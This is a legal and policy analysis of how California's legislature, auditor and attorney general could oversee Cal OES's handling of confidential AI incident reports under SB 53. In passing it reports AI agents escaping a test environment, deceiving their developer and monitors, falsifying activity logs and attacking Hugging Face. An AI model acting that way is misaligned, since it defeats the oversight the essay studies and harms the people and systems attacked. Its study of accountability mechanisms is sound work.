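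Still, this would be a strange way to oversee an agency, because the committee would need a complaint about a person even if the problem were a vague procedure or too few staff. It would also have to give public notice of the closed session and its purpose, so the press would learn that a Cal OES official faced a complaint. A court might decide that the provision covers only decisions about a person's job or conduct, and that the committee was holding a policy hearing. The constitution therefore probably contains no dependable basis for a closed session on a confidential AI report. Adding one would require an amendment approved by two-thirds of each house and then a majority of voters.

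The Legislature's rules for its own documents allow more confidentiality than its rules for meetings. The Legislative Open Records Act gives the public a right to inspect legislative records, but it exempts records that another state law exempts from disclosure or prohibits disclosing. It also lets the Legislature withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. SB 53 exempts AI reports only from the California Public Records Act, which does not govern the Legislature's records, so a journalist could argue that a report loses its protection once the Legislature receives it. That argument seems weak, because the Legislative Open Records Act's exemption for records protected under other state laws would probably cover the report. A committee could therefore lawfully keep an AI report confidential, but it could not meet in private to discuss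 it.

### Private briefings

The law on open legislative meetings defines a meeting as a gathering of a quorum of a house or committee, so Cal OES can speak privately to one member or a few. The constitution also allows members of the same party to meet privately as a caucus, but each party would need its own briefing, and Cal OES is not obliged to brief both.

In August, Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the Assembly's select committee on cybersecurity, advised her colleagues to "get OES to come into your office" for private briefings, according to CalMatters. In private, a legislator can ask basic questions without embarrassment and hear details that Cal OES would not give in a public hearing. Private briefings can also improve public oversight. If an official had explained privately why OpenAI's case did or did not involve deceiving the developer, Bauer-Kahan could have asked Snow about it in public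 without revealing anything sensitive.

But Cal OES decides what to say in these meetings. The official isn't under oath, nobody keeps a transcript, and members who hear different accounts may never find out. If a deputy director says that no report met the threshold, the legislator can't check this without seeing the reports. A legislator who hears something alarming may have promised not to repeat it, which makes it hard to explain to colleagues why they should support a bill or a subpoena.

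The knowledge also stays with individual legislators. Irwin has led the Assembly's work on cybersecurity for years, and at the August hearing Bauer-Kahan promised to continue that work when Irwin "heads off to Congress". The Legislature will lose whatever Irwin has learned in private meetings unless she has passed it on.

A statute could require Cal OES to let a few legislators from both parties, too few to make up a quorum of any committee, read AI reports at its offices and inspect the record of what staff did with them. This would fall between a briefing and a closed hearing. The legislators would see the documents instead of hearing a summary, but they still couldn't meet privately as a committee to question an official or vote on findings. Reading a document alone is not a meeting, so this access probably wouldn't require a constitutional amendment. The legislators could report publicly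 that Cal OES had left reports unread if the statute made clear that such a finding was not confidential.

### Security clearances

State officials can get federal security clearances, so a lack of clearances may not be what keeps legislators from seeing secret reports. California cannot grant these clearances itself. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2010, a federal agency, usually the Department of Homeland Security, can sponsor state officials who need classified information for their work. Officials normally go through a background investigation and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and even then may see only information they need to know. Governors can get access without the investigation. For other state officials, the usual level is Secret, one step below Top Secret.

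State legislators can in principle get clearances, because the order covers elected state officials. But a federal agency has to decide that a particular legislator needs one, and it has more obvious reasons to sponsor the people who run a state's cybersecurity center. Members of Congress, by contrast, have access to classified information because of their office. Past work in the military or an intelligence agency does not by itself entitle a state legislator to continued access.

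Federal classification rules should not matter for an ordinary AI report. They generally apply to information that the United States government owns, produces or controls, and an authorized federal official has to classify it. If OpenAI sends Cal OES an account of its own model's behavior, the account does not become classified just because California keeps it from the public. SB 53 doesn't require the Cal OES employees who read the reports to hold security clearances, although it uses the phrase "need to know", which is familiar from classified work. It would therefore be hard to justify requiring a clearance from a legislator who wanted to read the same reports.

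Some material that Cal OES holds could be closed to legislators without security clearances. Federal law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A risk summary that reproduced a model's detailed advice on building such a weapon could fall under those rules. A developer might also include the results of a federal agency's classified tests, or Cal OES might compare a report with classified intelligence about foreign hackers. Cal OES could usually separate this material from the rest. A report that a model had falsified its own activity logs would rarely contain restricted or classified information.

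Even if every member of the privacy committee held a federal clearance, article IV would still require the committee to question Cal OES in public. With a lawful private setting, legislators without clearances could read nearly all of what companies send. The state has much more control over the setting than over clearances, so it makes sense to start with the setting.

### The Legislative Analyst's Office

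Legislators have little time to study an obscure reporting program, and the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) exists partly to do such work for them. It has advised the Legislature since 1941 and answers to a budget committee with members from both houses. The governor does not appoint the analyst, so the office is far more independent of Cal OES than anyone in the administration could be.

The LAO's access to documents is weaker. It usually gets information by asking for it, and SB 53 gives it no right to confidential AI reports. Cal OES could perhaps share some reports with the LAO, because the act permits sending them to "the Legislature" and the LAO works for the Legislature. If Cal OES declined, the LAO could tell legislators what was missing, and they could decide whether to use their own powers.

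According to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, Cal OES expected to finish replacing the state's 9-1-1 system by 2022, at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and the expected completion date was 2030. Cal OES had paused the project in late 2024 after reports of outages and lost or misrouted calls at the first 23 dispatch centers to begin moving their voice calls to the new system. It then proposed replacing the regional design with a single statewide one.

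The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) wanted to know what had gone wrong, whether the new design would fix it and what the alternatives would cost. Cal OES had given the Legislature only high-level descriptions. The LAO recommended that legislators order a pause until Cal OES answered these questions, and consider halting the project for an independent review if it couldn't answer them by the governor's revised budget in May. The committee's staff added that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges".

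The LAO was able to identify the missing information and propose a specific response without confidential files. But the 9-1-1 project was expensive and years late, about 450 dispatch centers had direct experience of it, and television reporters had already covered its failures. The LAO would not have these advantages with AI incident reports. If Cal OES mishandled one, the LAO would have nothing like dispatchers' complaints about lost calls to alert it to the problem.

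The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's March 2026 agenda lists the governor's request for two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, about 0.02 percent of the agency's $3 billion budget. The same page lists a request for three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice, under the attorney general, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for its part of SB 53.

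Two people may be enough to process the filings. If five large developers each sent four internal-use risk summaries a year, Cal OES would receive 20, plus any incident reports. It is less clear whether two people could evaluate the contents. According to the agenda's description, the money would pay to set up channels for incident reports and risk summaries. The description does not mention reviewing the incident reports, which SB 53 requires and which takes the most expertise.

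The Legislature also gave Cal OES this job without a cost estimate. The administration said late amendments to the bill had kept the agency's costs out of its fiscal analysis. The agenda summarizes the LAO's views on the 9-1-1 project but gives none on the SB 53 request. The committee's staff recommended leaving the request open for a later decision.

In a closer budget review, the LAO could ask how many reports Cal OES had received, how many hours staff had spent on them, how many were waiting, and whether the agency paid outside experts for help. If nobody had worked on the risk summaries all year, the staff hours should show it. Cal OES already reports to the Legislature on the spending and activities of the cybersecurity center that runs the AI portal, according to the agency's *Reports to the Legislature*. It could add these figures to that report.

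These figures would be of little help in judging whether Cal OES made the right decision in a particular case. Whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company in a way that SB 53 covers depends on the evidence and on the meaning of the definition. A budget analyst doesn't have the files and isn't responsible for deciding the question. Workload figures could even mislead, because if Cal OES read the definition too narrowly, it would have few reports, no backlog and low costs, and the program would look well run.

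Cal OES's first yearly AI report is due on January 1, 2027, and the governor must propose a budget by January 10. Legislators have until June 15 to pass a budget, so the budget subcommittees can ask about the report in the spring while they decide the program's funding. Legislators can also ask the state auditor for an audit, which would go further into individual files.

### The October 2026 hearing

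On October 27, 2026, the Assembly held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Members questioned company executives and experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026), published by Abridged, the news site of Sacramento public broadcaster PBS KVIE. Bauer-Kahan said it was unacceptable to release these models "into the wild" and then live with the consequences. She promised a comprehensive package of bills when the Legislature returned.

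Leathley's summary of the hearing includes no questions about how the state's own agencies had performed. The focus on companies is understandable, because they knew the most about the incidents and SB 53's definitions did not cover the kind of event that worried legislators most. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, had called its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake, according to Pho. Cal OES's first yearly report was also two months away.

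But the members had good reason to ask about Cal OES, and much of what they needed to know was not secret. Snow had told the Assembly in August that the cybersecurity center was still writing its procedures for AI reports, so by October they could have asked whether it had finished. They could also have asked how many incident reports and risk summaries had arrived, and who had read them. METR's findings had come out after Snow's testimony, so they could have asked whether Cal OES had reconsidered its view of the OpenAI incident, a question an official could have answered in open session.

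## The state auditor as a substitute for an inspector general

Even if legislators had asked Cal OES those questions in October, they would have had to trust its answers, because they had nobody to check them against its files. An inspector general could do that at a federal agency, but Cal OES does not appear to have one. The nearest equivalent in Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), which describes its internal oversight, is an Office of Internal Audits.

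Cal OES's internal auditors assess risks across the agency, audit the riskiest operations and take whistleblower complaints. They send their audit reports to two chief deputy directors, who are responsible for enforcing the recommendations. In December 2025, one of the two was Christina Curry, who later became acting director. The internal auditors can probably see whatever they need, but they work for the people whose decisions they would have to criticize. Cal OES signed its accountability report nine days before SB 53 took effect. The report identified only one risk, the loss of staff through retirements and turnover, and did not mention AI.

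Two other departments can audit Cal OES. The Department of General Services, which handles state purchasing and property, examined whether Cal OES had followed state business policies (*Audit of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services*, 2023). The Department of Finance can look at confidential files unless a law specifically bars it (Public.Law, *Government Code section 13293.1*). But both departments answer to the governor, as the director of Cal OES does.

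### California's existing inspectors general

California has inspectors general for its prisons, its high-speed rail project and its transportation spending. The Legislature created the prison office in 1994 and made it independent in 1998, after hearings about Corcoran State Prison, where guards had shot and killed several inmates and were accused of staging fights between prisoners. Lawmakers created the rail inspector general in 2022, when the project was years late and far over budget, in the same deal that released $4.2 billion in bond money for construction. In 2017, the Legislature raised fuel taxes and vehicle fees to bring in about $5 billion a year, and it set up the transportation inspector general's office as an independent audit office at the Department of Transportation to reassure the people paying them.

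The governor appoints all three inspectors general for fixed terms, and the Senate must confirm them. The governor can remove the ones for prisons and transportation only for good cause, so they are safer from dismissal than most federal inspectors general. The Legislature can still narrow their powers. From 2011 to 2019, it barred the prison inspector general from starting audits without a request from the governor or legislative leaders.

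Lawmakers created or strengthened these inspector general offices after a public scandal or when a great deal of money was at stake. The AI reporting program costs very little, and its failures would probably stay secret, so lawmakers are unlikely to create an inspector general for it. For now, the state auditor is the closest substitute.

### The auditor's access to the files

State Auditor Grant Parks runs an office of just over 200 people, about 120 of them audit staff. The office must be independent of both "the executive branch and legislative control", according to LegalFina's *Section § 8543*. The governor chooses the auditor, but from a list of nominees drawn up by the Joint Legislative Audit Committee. The committee, made up of seven senators and seven Assembly members, also decides most requests for audits. By December 2026 it had posted information for people interested in becoming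 the next auditor on its page *Welcome to the Joint Committee on Legislative Audit*.

Section 8545.2 of the Government Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the auditor examine and copy "any and all" records of any state agency. A confidentiality law can block this only if it "specifically refers to and precludes" the auditor's access. An official who refuses commits a misdemeanor. An agency that hands over a privileged document keeps the privilege, which removes a common excuse for refusing. As written, the auditor's right to see files is about as strong as a federal inspector general's.

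The auditor can also examine the records of private companies that an audited agency regulates, but only as far as the agency's own staff could. Since Cal OES has no express power to inspect a developer's logs or systems, the auditor probably couldn't inspect them either. The auditor could find that Cal OES had ignored a report from OpenAI, but could not determine whether OpenAI had left something out of the report.

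### The need-to-know limit

Cal OES might try to withhold the internal-use risk summaries from the auditor. SB 53 restricts these to personnel who need to know, and the agency's lawyers could argue that the auditor's staff are not agency personnel. They could also argue that SB 53 should prevail over the audit law because courts often favor the newer and more specific statute.

This argument would probably fail. SB 53 does not mention the state auditor, so its need-to-know clause does not specifically preclude the auditor's access. Section 8545.2 also treats the auditor's representatives as employees or officers of the audited agency for the purpose of seeing records, so an auditor assigned to the summaries would count as personnel with a need to read them. On this reading the two laws do not conflict, and courts prefer readings that avoid conflict.

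The clause would still have some effect on an audit, because Cal OES could reasonably ask the auditor to name a small team and let only its members see the summaries.

### What the auditor can publish

The auditor's staff must follow the same limits on releasing information as Cal OES employees. The California State Auditor notes on its public records page that an employee who discloses legally restricted records commits a misdemeanor, and on its *About Us* page that it keeps its audit work confidential until it publishes a final report.

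The auditor could still publish much of what matters about Cal OES's performance. Cal OES must release anonymized figures in its own yearly report, so it could hardly claim that all such figures are dangerous to publish. For instance, the auditor could report that Cal OES received twelve incident reports, opened seven and took an average of four months to open them.

The auditor would have more trouble publishing a finding that Cal OES had misread the law in a particular case. To show that an official had wrongly dismissed a report of deception, the auditor would have to describe what the model did, which might identify the company. The auditor could leave out those details and say only that Cal OES had kept no written reasons for its decision. The auditor probably could not send the full file to legislators, because the clause in SB 53 on sharing reports authorizes only Cal OES and the attorney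 general to do so.

### How an audit starts

Most audits of state agencies begin with a legislator's request. Under the rules of the Joint Legislative Audit Committee, the chair sends the request to the auditor, who estimates what the audit would involve and cost. The committee then debates the request in an open meeting, and at least four of its members from each house must vote to approve it. The auditor must then conduct the approved audit, as far as funding and the committee's priorities allow.

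The Legislature can also order an audit by statute. These audits take priority over all others, according to the Joint Legislative Audit Committee's *Audits 101* page. One of them will examine Cal OES's long-delayed 9-1-1 project. The California State Auditor's *Reports Coming Soon* page still listed that audit as pending in November 2026.

The auditor can take some action without legislators. A section of FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* lets the auditor identify an agency as being at high risk of problems such as waste or mismanagement, audit it and require it to report on its progress. The auditor labeled Cal OES high risk after a 2013 audit found major deficiencies in disaster preparedness, then removed the label when a follow-up found improvement, according to California Healthline's *Audit*. The California State Auditor's *2025-601 State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) named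 Cal OES again, along with the Department of Water Resources, over the state's water infrastructure.

The auditor could in principle add AI reporting to the high-risk list. But the high-risk program is meant for serious problems, and an auditor would see few outward signs of one in a two-person unit whose files are secret.

### Complaints from state employees

A Cal OES employee who knew that serious reports were going unread could tell the auditor. The California Whistleblower Protection Act lets state employees and members of the public report "improper governmental activity", a term that covers breaking the law as well as serious waste, misconduct or incompetence. The auditor can investigate such conduct without a complaint or a committee vote.

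A complaint to the state auditor would work well for an unread incident report, because leaving a developer's report unopened for months would arguably break the law. The employee would not need to leak documents, as Cindy Ossias did at the Department of Insurance. They could tell the auditor that the report existed and nobody had read it, and the auditor could then demand the file under section 8545.2. A complaint about an unread risk summary would be much weaker, because nobody has a duty to read those summaries.

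If the auditor finds wrongdoing, the head of the agency must report what action it has taken within 60 days, and then report monthly until it has finished (California Legislature, 2009). The investigation stays confidential unless the auditor decides to publish. This process is weak because it depends on somebody speaking up. About two people are assigned to the AI program, so the employee most likely to know about a neglected report may be the one who neglected it, and a colleague who complained would be easy to identify.

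### Auditing secret files: the fusion centers

The auditor is already examining a secretive operation that Cal OES helps to run. California's fusion centers are offices where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence about threats. Cal OES, the Highway Patrol and the state Department of Justice jointly run the State Threat Assessment Center, which leads them. In March 2026 Senator Sabrina Cervantes asked the audit committee for an audit of the fusion centers, arguing that they had operated for decades without meaningful oversight.

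Parks warned the committee about several obstacles, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Joint Legislative Audit Committee* (2026). He has no jurisdiction over the federal government or its intelligence. The centers might claim that his staff lacked the necessary security clearances, and the law might restrict what he could publish. He said the audit would take discussions between lawyers on both sides, but he did not say it was impossible. His published plan for the audit, the California State Auditor's *2026-134 California Fusion Centers*, contains the phrase "to the extent possible" seven times.

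The audit request also met political opposition. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio called it a "political witch hunt" and said the centers should concentrate on terrorist threats after the recent military action against Iran. None of the agencies sent anyone to testify. John Harabedian, the committee's chair, said he might have been more open to the criticism if they had "bothered to show up". Nine members voted for the audit, one voted against and four did not vote, according to CalMatters' *After immigration arrests, California lawmakers wonder* (2026).

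An auditor should have less trouble getting access to the AI reports, since federal classification would rarely apply to them. SB 53 also gives Cal OES clear duties that an auditor can check. A legislator might still object that the audit would distract the state's cybersecurity staff during an emergency, and AI incidents are now fairly frequent, so it may always be possible to raise that objection.

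An agency could also dispute the auditor's authority in court. The committee approved an audit of the city of Huntington Beach in 2024, and more than two years later the audit was still on hold because of litigation. A state agency is less able to resist an audit than a city is, but even a weak legal argument can take months to settle.

### Earlier audits of Cal OES

In December 2019 the auditor published a report on how well California protected older people, people with disabilities and people with limited English during disasters. It covered Cal OES and Butte, Sonoma and Ventura counties, which had all suffered severe wildfires. None of the counties had complete and up-to-date plans for alerting, evacuating and sheltering these residents, Valleywide Newspaper reported.

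Cal OES had not given local governments the guidance state law required on identifying people who would need help, according to Courthouse News. It had also drawn up its own plans without involving people with such needs, and its warning guidelines did not explain how to alert residents with hearing impairments. Cal OES posted some guidance on its website but never told anyone it was there, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Art Botterell, a former emergency services coordinator at Cal OES, called the agency a "low-performing paper mill".

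One of the audit's findings is directly relevant to AI reports. State law requires Cal OES to review the response to a declared emergency and report on the lessons. According to LAist, there were 65 emergency proclamations between 2014 and 2018, and Cal OES completed eight reviews. The law now allows 180 days for a review, but 23 were still unfinished in 2026. The reviews are large jobs, but the delays show that Cal OES can leave a legally required review unfinished for years, and that an audit may expose the problem without fixing it.

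The auditor cannot make an agency comply, and depends on follow-up and on pressure from legislators. The California State Auditor's July 2003 audit, *Governor's Office of Emergency Services*, found that the office needed to oversee the state's emergency plans better, and the auditor later published the office's account of its progress as of August 2004. The audit committee can also call officials back to explain what they have done, as it did in March 2025 about the 2019 audit.

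The auditor's latest work in this field is a report of about 200 pages, published on December 1, 2026, on how state and local agencies prepared for and responded to the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The auditor found delayed evacuation alerts, communication failures and gaps in planning, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026).

### An audit of the first year of AI reports

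Suppose that Cal OES's first yearly report, due on January 1, 2027, lists no critical safety incidents, and an Assembly member wants an audit to check this. The fusion centers audit is a realistic guide to how long that would take. Cervantes requested it in a letter dated February 11, 2026 (California Legislature, *Request for an Audit of Fusion Centers in California*, 2026), and the committee voted on March 24. In June, Parks told the committee that he had begun only one of the audits it approved in March and expected to start the other four by August, according to CalMatters. He expects to publish the fusion centers report in summer 2027.

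At the same pace, the Assembly member would send the request in February 2027, the committee would approve it in late March, the auditor would start work between June and August, and the report would come out in the summer of 2028. This pace is not unusually slow. According to the Joint Legislative Audit Committee's *Audit Requests* (2026) page, the committee heard the request for the Los Angeles fires audit on June 18, 2025, more than 17 months before the audit's publication.

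Developers must act much faster. If a company discovered on January 10, 2026 that a model had deceived its monitors, it had 15 days, until January 25, to tell Cal OES. If nobody at Cal OES opened the report, the public would learn of it roughly two and a half years later. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, and the officials responsible might have left their jobs.

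While the Legislature is in recess, the committee's chair and vice chair can speed up an urgent audit by approving it on their own, if it costs no more than $320,000. The California State Auditor (2026) estimated that an audit of the Orange County Board of Education would take 4,198 hours and cost about $839,600, or $200 an hour. At that rate, $320,000 pays for 1,600 hours, roughly four auditors working for ten weeks. Parks has described audits of 2,700 and 3,500 hours as medium-sized, so this would be a small one, but it might be enough for a program with two employees and a few dozen documents.

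Any one of the 14 members can block the urgent route, though. The auditor must wait five working days after members learn of the approval, and an objection in that time sends the request to the next regular meeting. An audit involving cybersecurity and some of the state's largest companies would have a fair chance of drawing an objection.

The auditors would learn things that nobody outside Cal OES can now. They could compare the date each report arrived with the date someone opened it, and check whether Cal OES had treated developers' schedules for risk summaries consistently. They could also look for any record that officials had considered the deception part of the definition before deciding that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face fell below the threshold. They would probably need to hire a technical consultant to judge whether that decision was right.

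The larger difficulty is that SB 53 gives the auditors few standards to apply. The auditor describes this kind of work as "comparing what should be happening to what is happening", and the law contains little about what should be happening inside Cal OES. Without a deadline for reviews, the auditors could call a six-month delay unwise but might struggle to call it unlawful. They could use Cal OES's own procedures as a standard, if the agency has finished writing them.

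### The case for a dedicated inspector general

An inspector general for Cal OES could work much faster than the state auditor, mainly because he or she would already be at the agency. The table compares the auditor with an inspector general that the Legislature might create on the model of California's existing ones.

| Test | State auditor | Inspector general for Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Can it see the documents? | Yes, unless a law specifically bars the auditor | Yes, if the Legislature grants the same access |
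| Can it act on its own initiative? | Partly: through investigations of improper activity and the high-risk program, while most other audits need a committee vote or a statute | Yes, if the Legislature allows it |
| Is it independent of the agency's chief? | Yes, and largely independent of the governor | Yes, but the governor would appoint the inspector general |
| Can it tell anyone what it found? | Yes, in public reports that leave out restricted information | Yes, probably with the same limits |

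The state auditor matches an inspector general on access and publication and is somewhat more independent. But an inspector general can act without permission and, more importantly, has an advantage in timing. With standing access to the AI files, an inspector general could check every month which reports had arrived and which were still unopened. An inspector general would also get to know the subject, whereas each new audit team would have to learn what a frontier model is and why a falsified activity log might matter.

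One objection to creating an inspector general is that there may be too little to inspect. Checking a year's paperwork might take only a few weeks. An office with a lawyer and a couple of investigators could easily cost more than the two-person AI program, and would need some of the same scarce specialists.

However, the number of reports is a poor measure of the stakes. One ignored warning about a model that deceives its developer could matter more than a hundred late disaster grants. That is a good reason for someone to check the files promptly, but it doesn't follow that the job needs its own office.

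An inspector general for all of Cal OES would be easier to justify, because the 9-1-1 project and the overdue disaster reviews alone would provide plenty of work. But the AI reports would then be a tiny part of the inspector general's work, as they are of the agency's, and might be neglected in the same way.

The Legislature could get much of the benefit of an inspector general more cheaply by using the existing state auditor. It could require an audit of the AI program every year or two. These audits would not need the committee vote and would take priority over audits that legislators request, though the Legislature's rules would require the bill to include funding. The Legislature could also require Cal OES to send the auditor a monthly log, without incident details, showing when each report arrived, when someone opened it and when the agency reached a decision. If the log showed that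 a report had gone unopened for six weeks, the auditor could start an investigation without waiting for a complaint.

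## The attorney general as enforcer and as the state's lawyer

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. The California Legislature did not give this power to district attorneys, Cal OES or people harmed by a model. The state auditor could find that Cal OES had left a developer's report unread, but could not act against a developer that never sent one.

The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The attorney general can seek it when a large frontier developer:

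- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or produces one that falls short of the requirements;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how well it follows its own safety framework;
- breaks the commitments in that framework.

The rule on misleading statements isn't limited to public statements, so it should also cover a false account in a confidential report to Cal OES. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that don't.

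To enforce the first two rules, the attorney general needs to know what Cal OES has received. If a large developer quietly stopped sending its internal-use risk summaries, the public would not know. The attorney general could not tell that a summary was late, because a developer that sets its own schedule sends that schedule to Cal OES.

### The Midas Project's allegations

Anyone can check the documents that developers publish, and outsiders already have. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state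 law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader allegation that the group made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the safety policy that SB 53 requires. The framework committed the company to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine which safeguards applied. But OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

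OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its safety work. In OpenAI's account, the newer document only explains how that work fits particular regulations. OpenAI did publish serious findings under the older policy, including the highest possible rating, "critical", for Astra's hacking ability.

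This defense is fairly good for cyber offense, where a court might accept that OpenAI had in substance done the assessment under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. SB 53 lets a company choose its own commitments and then requires it to keep them, so OpenAI can't easily argue that its published framework is only a guide for regulators.

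The missing tiers could mean either of two violations. If OpenAI never assigned them, it probably broke its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it probably broke a separate rule requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Only OpenAI's internal records would show which violation, if either, occurred.

A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight. OpenAI's summaries of internal-use risk, which Cal OES may hold, might therefore show whether the company had assessed loss of control at all. But these summaries are the only kind of report that the act's sharing clause leaves out.

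Even a successful case would cost OpenAI little. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety policy might hurt the company more than either penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have announced any action over the missing tiers.

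### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In response to the Hugging Face attack, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September and sued the company in San Francisco on November 16. When he served the subpoena, he said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

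In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping from its test environment. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies.

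SB 53 penalizes misleading statements and broken safety policies, but the complaint's caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a role, because an unfair competition claim in California can rest on a violation of another statute. But the older laws have practical advantages. SB 53 provides only for penalties, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works. The penalty for unfair competition is much smaller than SB 53's, at up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the unfair competition law and a related law on false advertising.

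Neither of the older laws depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta can therefore argue that the attack endangered the public without disputing the view at Cal OES that OpenAI did not have to report it. A judge could rule for him without deciding whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general learned of these cases by investigating. OpenAI may not have had to report any of them to Cal OES under SB 53, because loss of control alone is not a critical safety incident.

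Bonta says the company otherwise gave him only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. If Bonta is right, a company facing a subpoena from the state's chief law officer withheld most of what he wanted. Cal OES, which has no express power to demand records, could hardly expect fuller answers.

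Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most developers, such as Google and Meta, because his office oversees charities in California and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he obtained commitments on safety and on the use of charitable assets after an 18-month investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

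### Getting to what Cal OES holds

The simplest way for the attorney general to see an incident report is for Cal OES to send it. SB 53 lets Cal OES share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", which surely include the department that enforces the act. But the act doesn't require Cal OES to refer any report, even one in which a developer comes close to admitting a violation. If a company reported an incident 60 days after discovering it, Cal OES could review the report, note that it was 45 days late and take no further action.

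The sharing clause also lets the attorney general pass incident reports to others, which makes sense only if he sometimes has them. The drafters may have kept this wording from the July 2025 version of the bill, under which he would have received the reports himself. Even if they did, the wording suggests that the Legislature did not mean to keep the reports from him.

The attorney general's office already has a less formal channel, because section 8586.5 of the Government Code gives it a representative at the cybersecurity center that runs the AI reporting portal. That representative could ask whether any developer had missed a deadline. Cal OES might reply that someone who deals with cyber threats has no specific need to see reports on internal use, but that would be harder to argue to a lawyer investigating a violation of SB 53.

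The attorney general can also seek information directly from the developer. Sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code let him, as the head of a state department, demand documents and testimony in an investigation and ask a court to enforce the demand. He could require OpenAI to produce a copy of everything it had sent to Cal OES, including the risk summaries. This avoids the gap in the sharing clause and any argument about need to know, since those rules bind Cal OES and not OpenAI. Lawyers in the suit against OpenAI could request the same documents.

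None of this helps much with oversight of the agency. A subpoena to OpenAI could show that the company sent a report on March 3, but not whether anyone at Cal OES opened it. The attorney general would need the agency's own records to find that out. He would probably ask for them instead of issuing a subpoena, because Cal OES is normally his client.

### Suing companies and defending agencies

By most measures, the attorney general is well placed to challenge Cal OES. Californians elect him separately from the governor, who can't dismiss him. He can start an investigation without a complaint or a committee vote, and he has far more lawyers than the agency has AI staff. But the attorney general and the governor can be politically close. Governor Newsom and Attorney General Bonta are both Democrats, and Newsom appointed Bonta to fill a vacancy in 2021. Bonta later won an election for the post.

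The attorney general is also the state's lawyer, which can conflict with his role as enforcer. Sections 11040 and 12511 of the Government Code put him in charge of most of the state's legal business, and most agencies need his written consent before they hire anyone else to represent them in court. If a journalist or a public interest group sued Cal OES for failing to review incident reports, his office would ordinarily defend the agency. His lawyers could argue in one case that OpenAI had hidden a serious danger, and in another that Cal OES had been entitled to treat the same event as unreportable.

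The California Supreme Court addressed this kind of conflict in *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown* (1981). Attorney General George Deukmejian had tried to sue Governor Jerry Brown over a labor relations law for state employees, after his office had advised a state agency involved in the same dispute. The court stopped him, holding that an attorney general who believes an agency is acting illegally may stop representing it but may not then take the other side against his client.

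Under the same rule, Bonta might be unable to sue Cal OES for wrongly concluding that OpenAI's incident was not reportable if his lawyers helped the agency reach that conclusion. It isn't publicly known whether they did. He could still sue OpenAI for failing to report, since OpenAI is not his client, but he would then be asking a judge to reject a reading of the law that his own office had advised on.

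Bonta's current lawsuit against OpenAI also puts some strain on the relationship. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that Cal OES saw no reportable incident. That would be a weak defense to a nuisance claim, but it might help the company in court or in the press. They might also ask for the agency's records. Bonta would then have good reason to say publicly that Cal OES had misread SB 53, but equally good reason to avoid a quarrel with a client in the middle of a case.

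SB 53 has no rule for keeping the two roles apart, so the general rules on lawyers' conflicts apply. The attorney general's office has separate divisions for consumer protection and for defending agencies, and courts have sometimes accepted this kind of separation. In *Howitt v. Superior Court* (1992), a deputy sheriff appealed a decision by the county that employed him. The county's law office wanted to argue against him and also advise the board hearing the appeal. An appeals court allowed this only if the office could show that it had screened the two sets of lawyers from each other.

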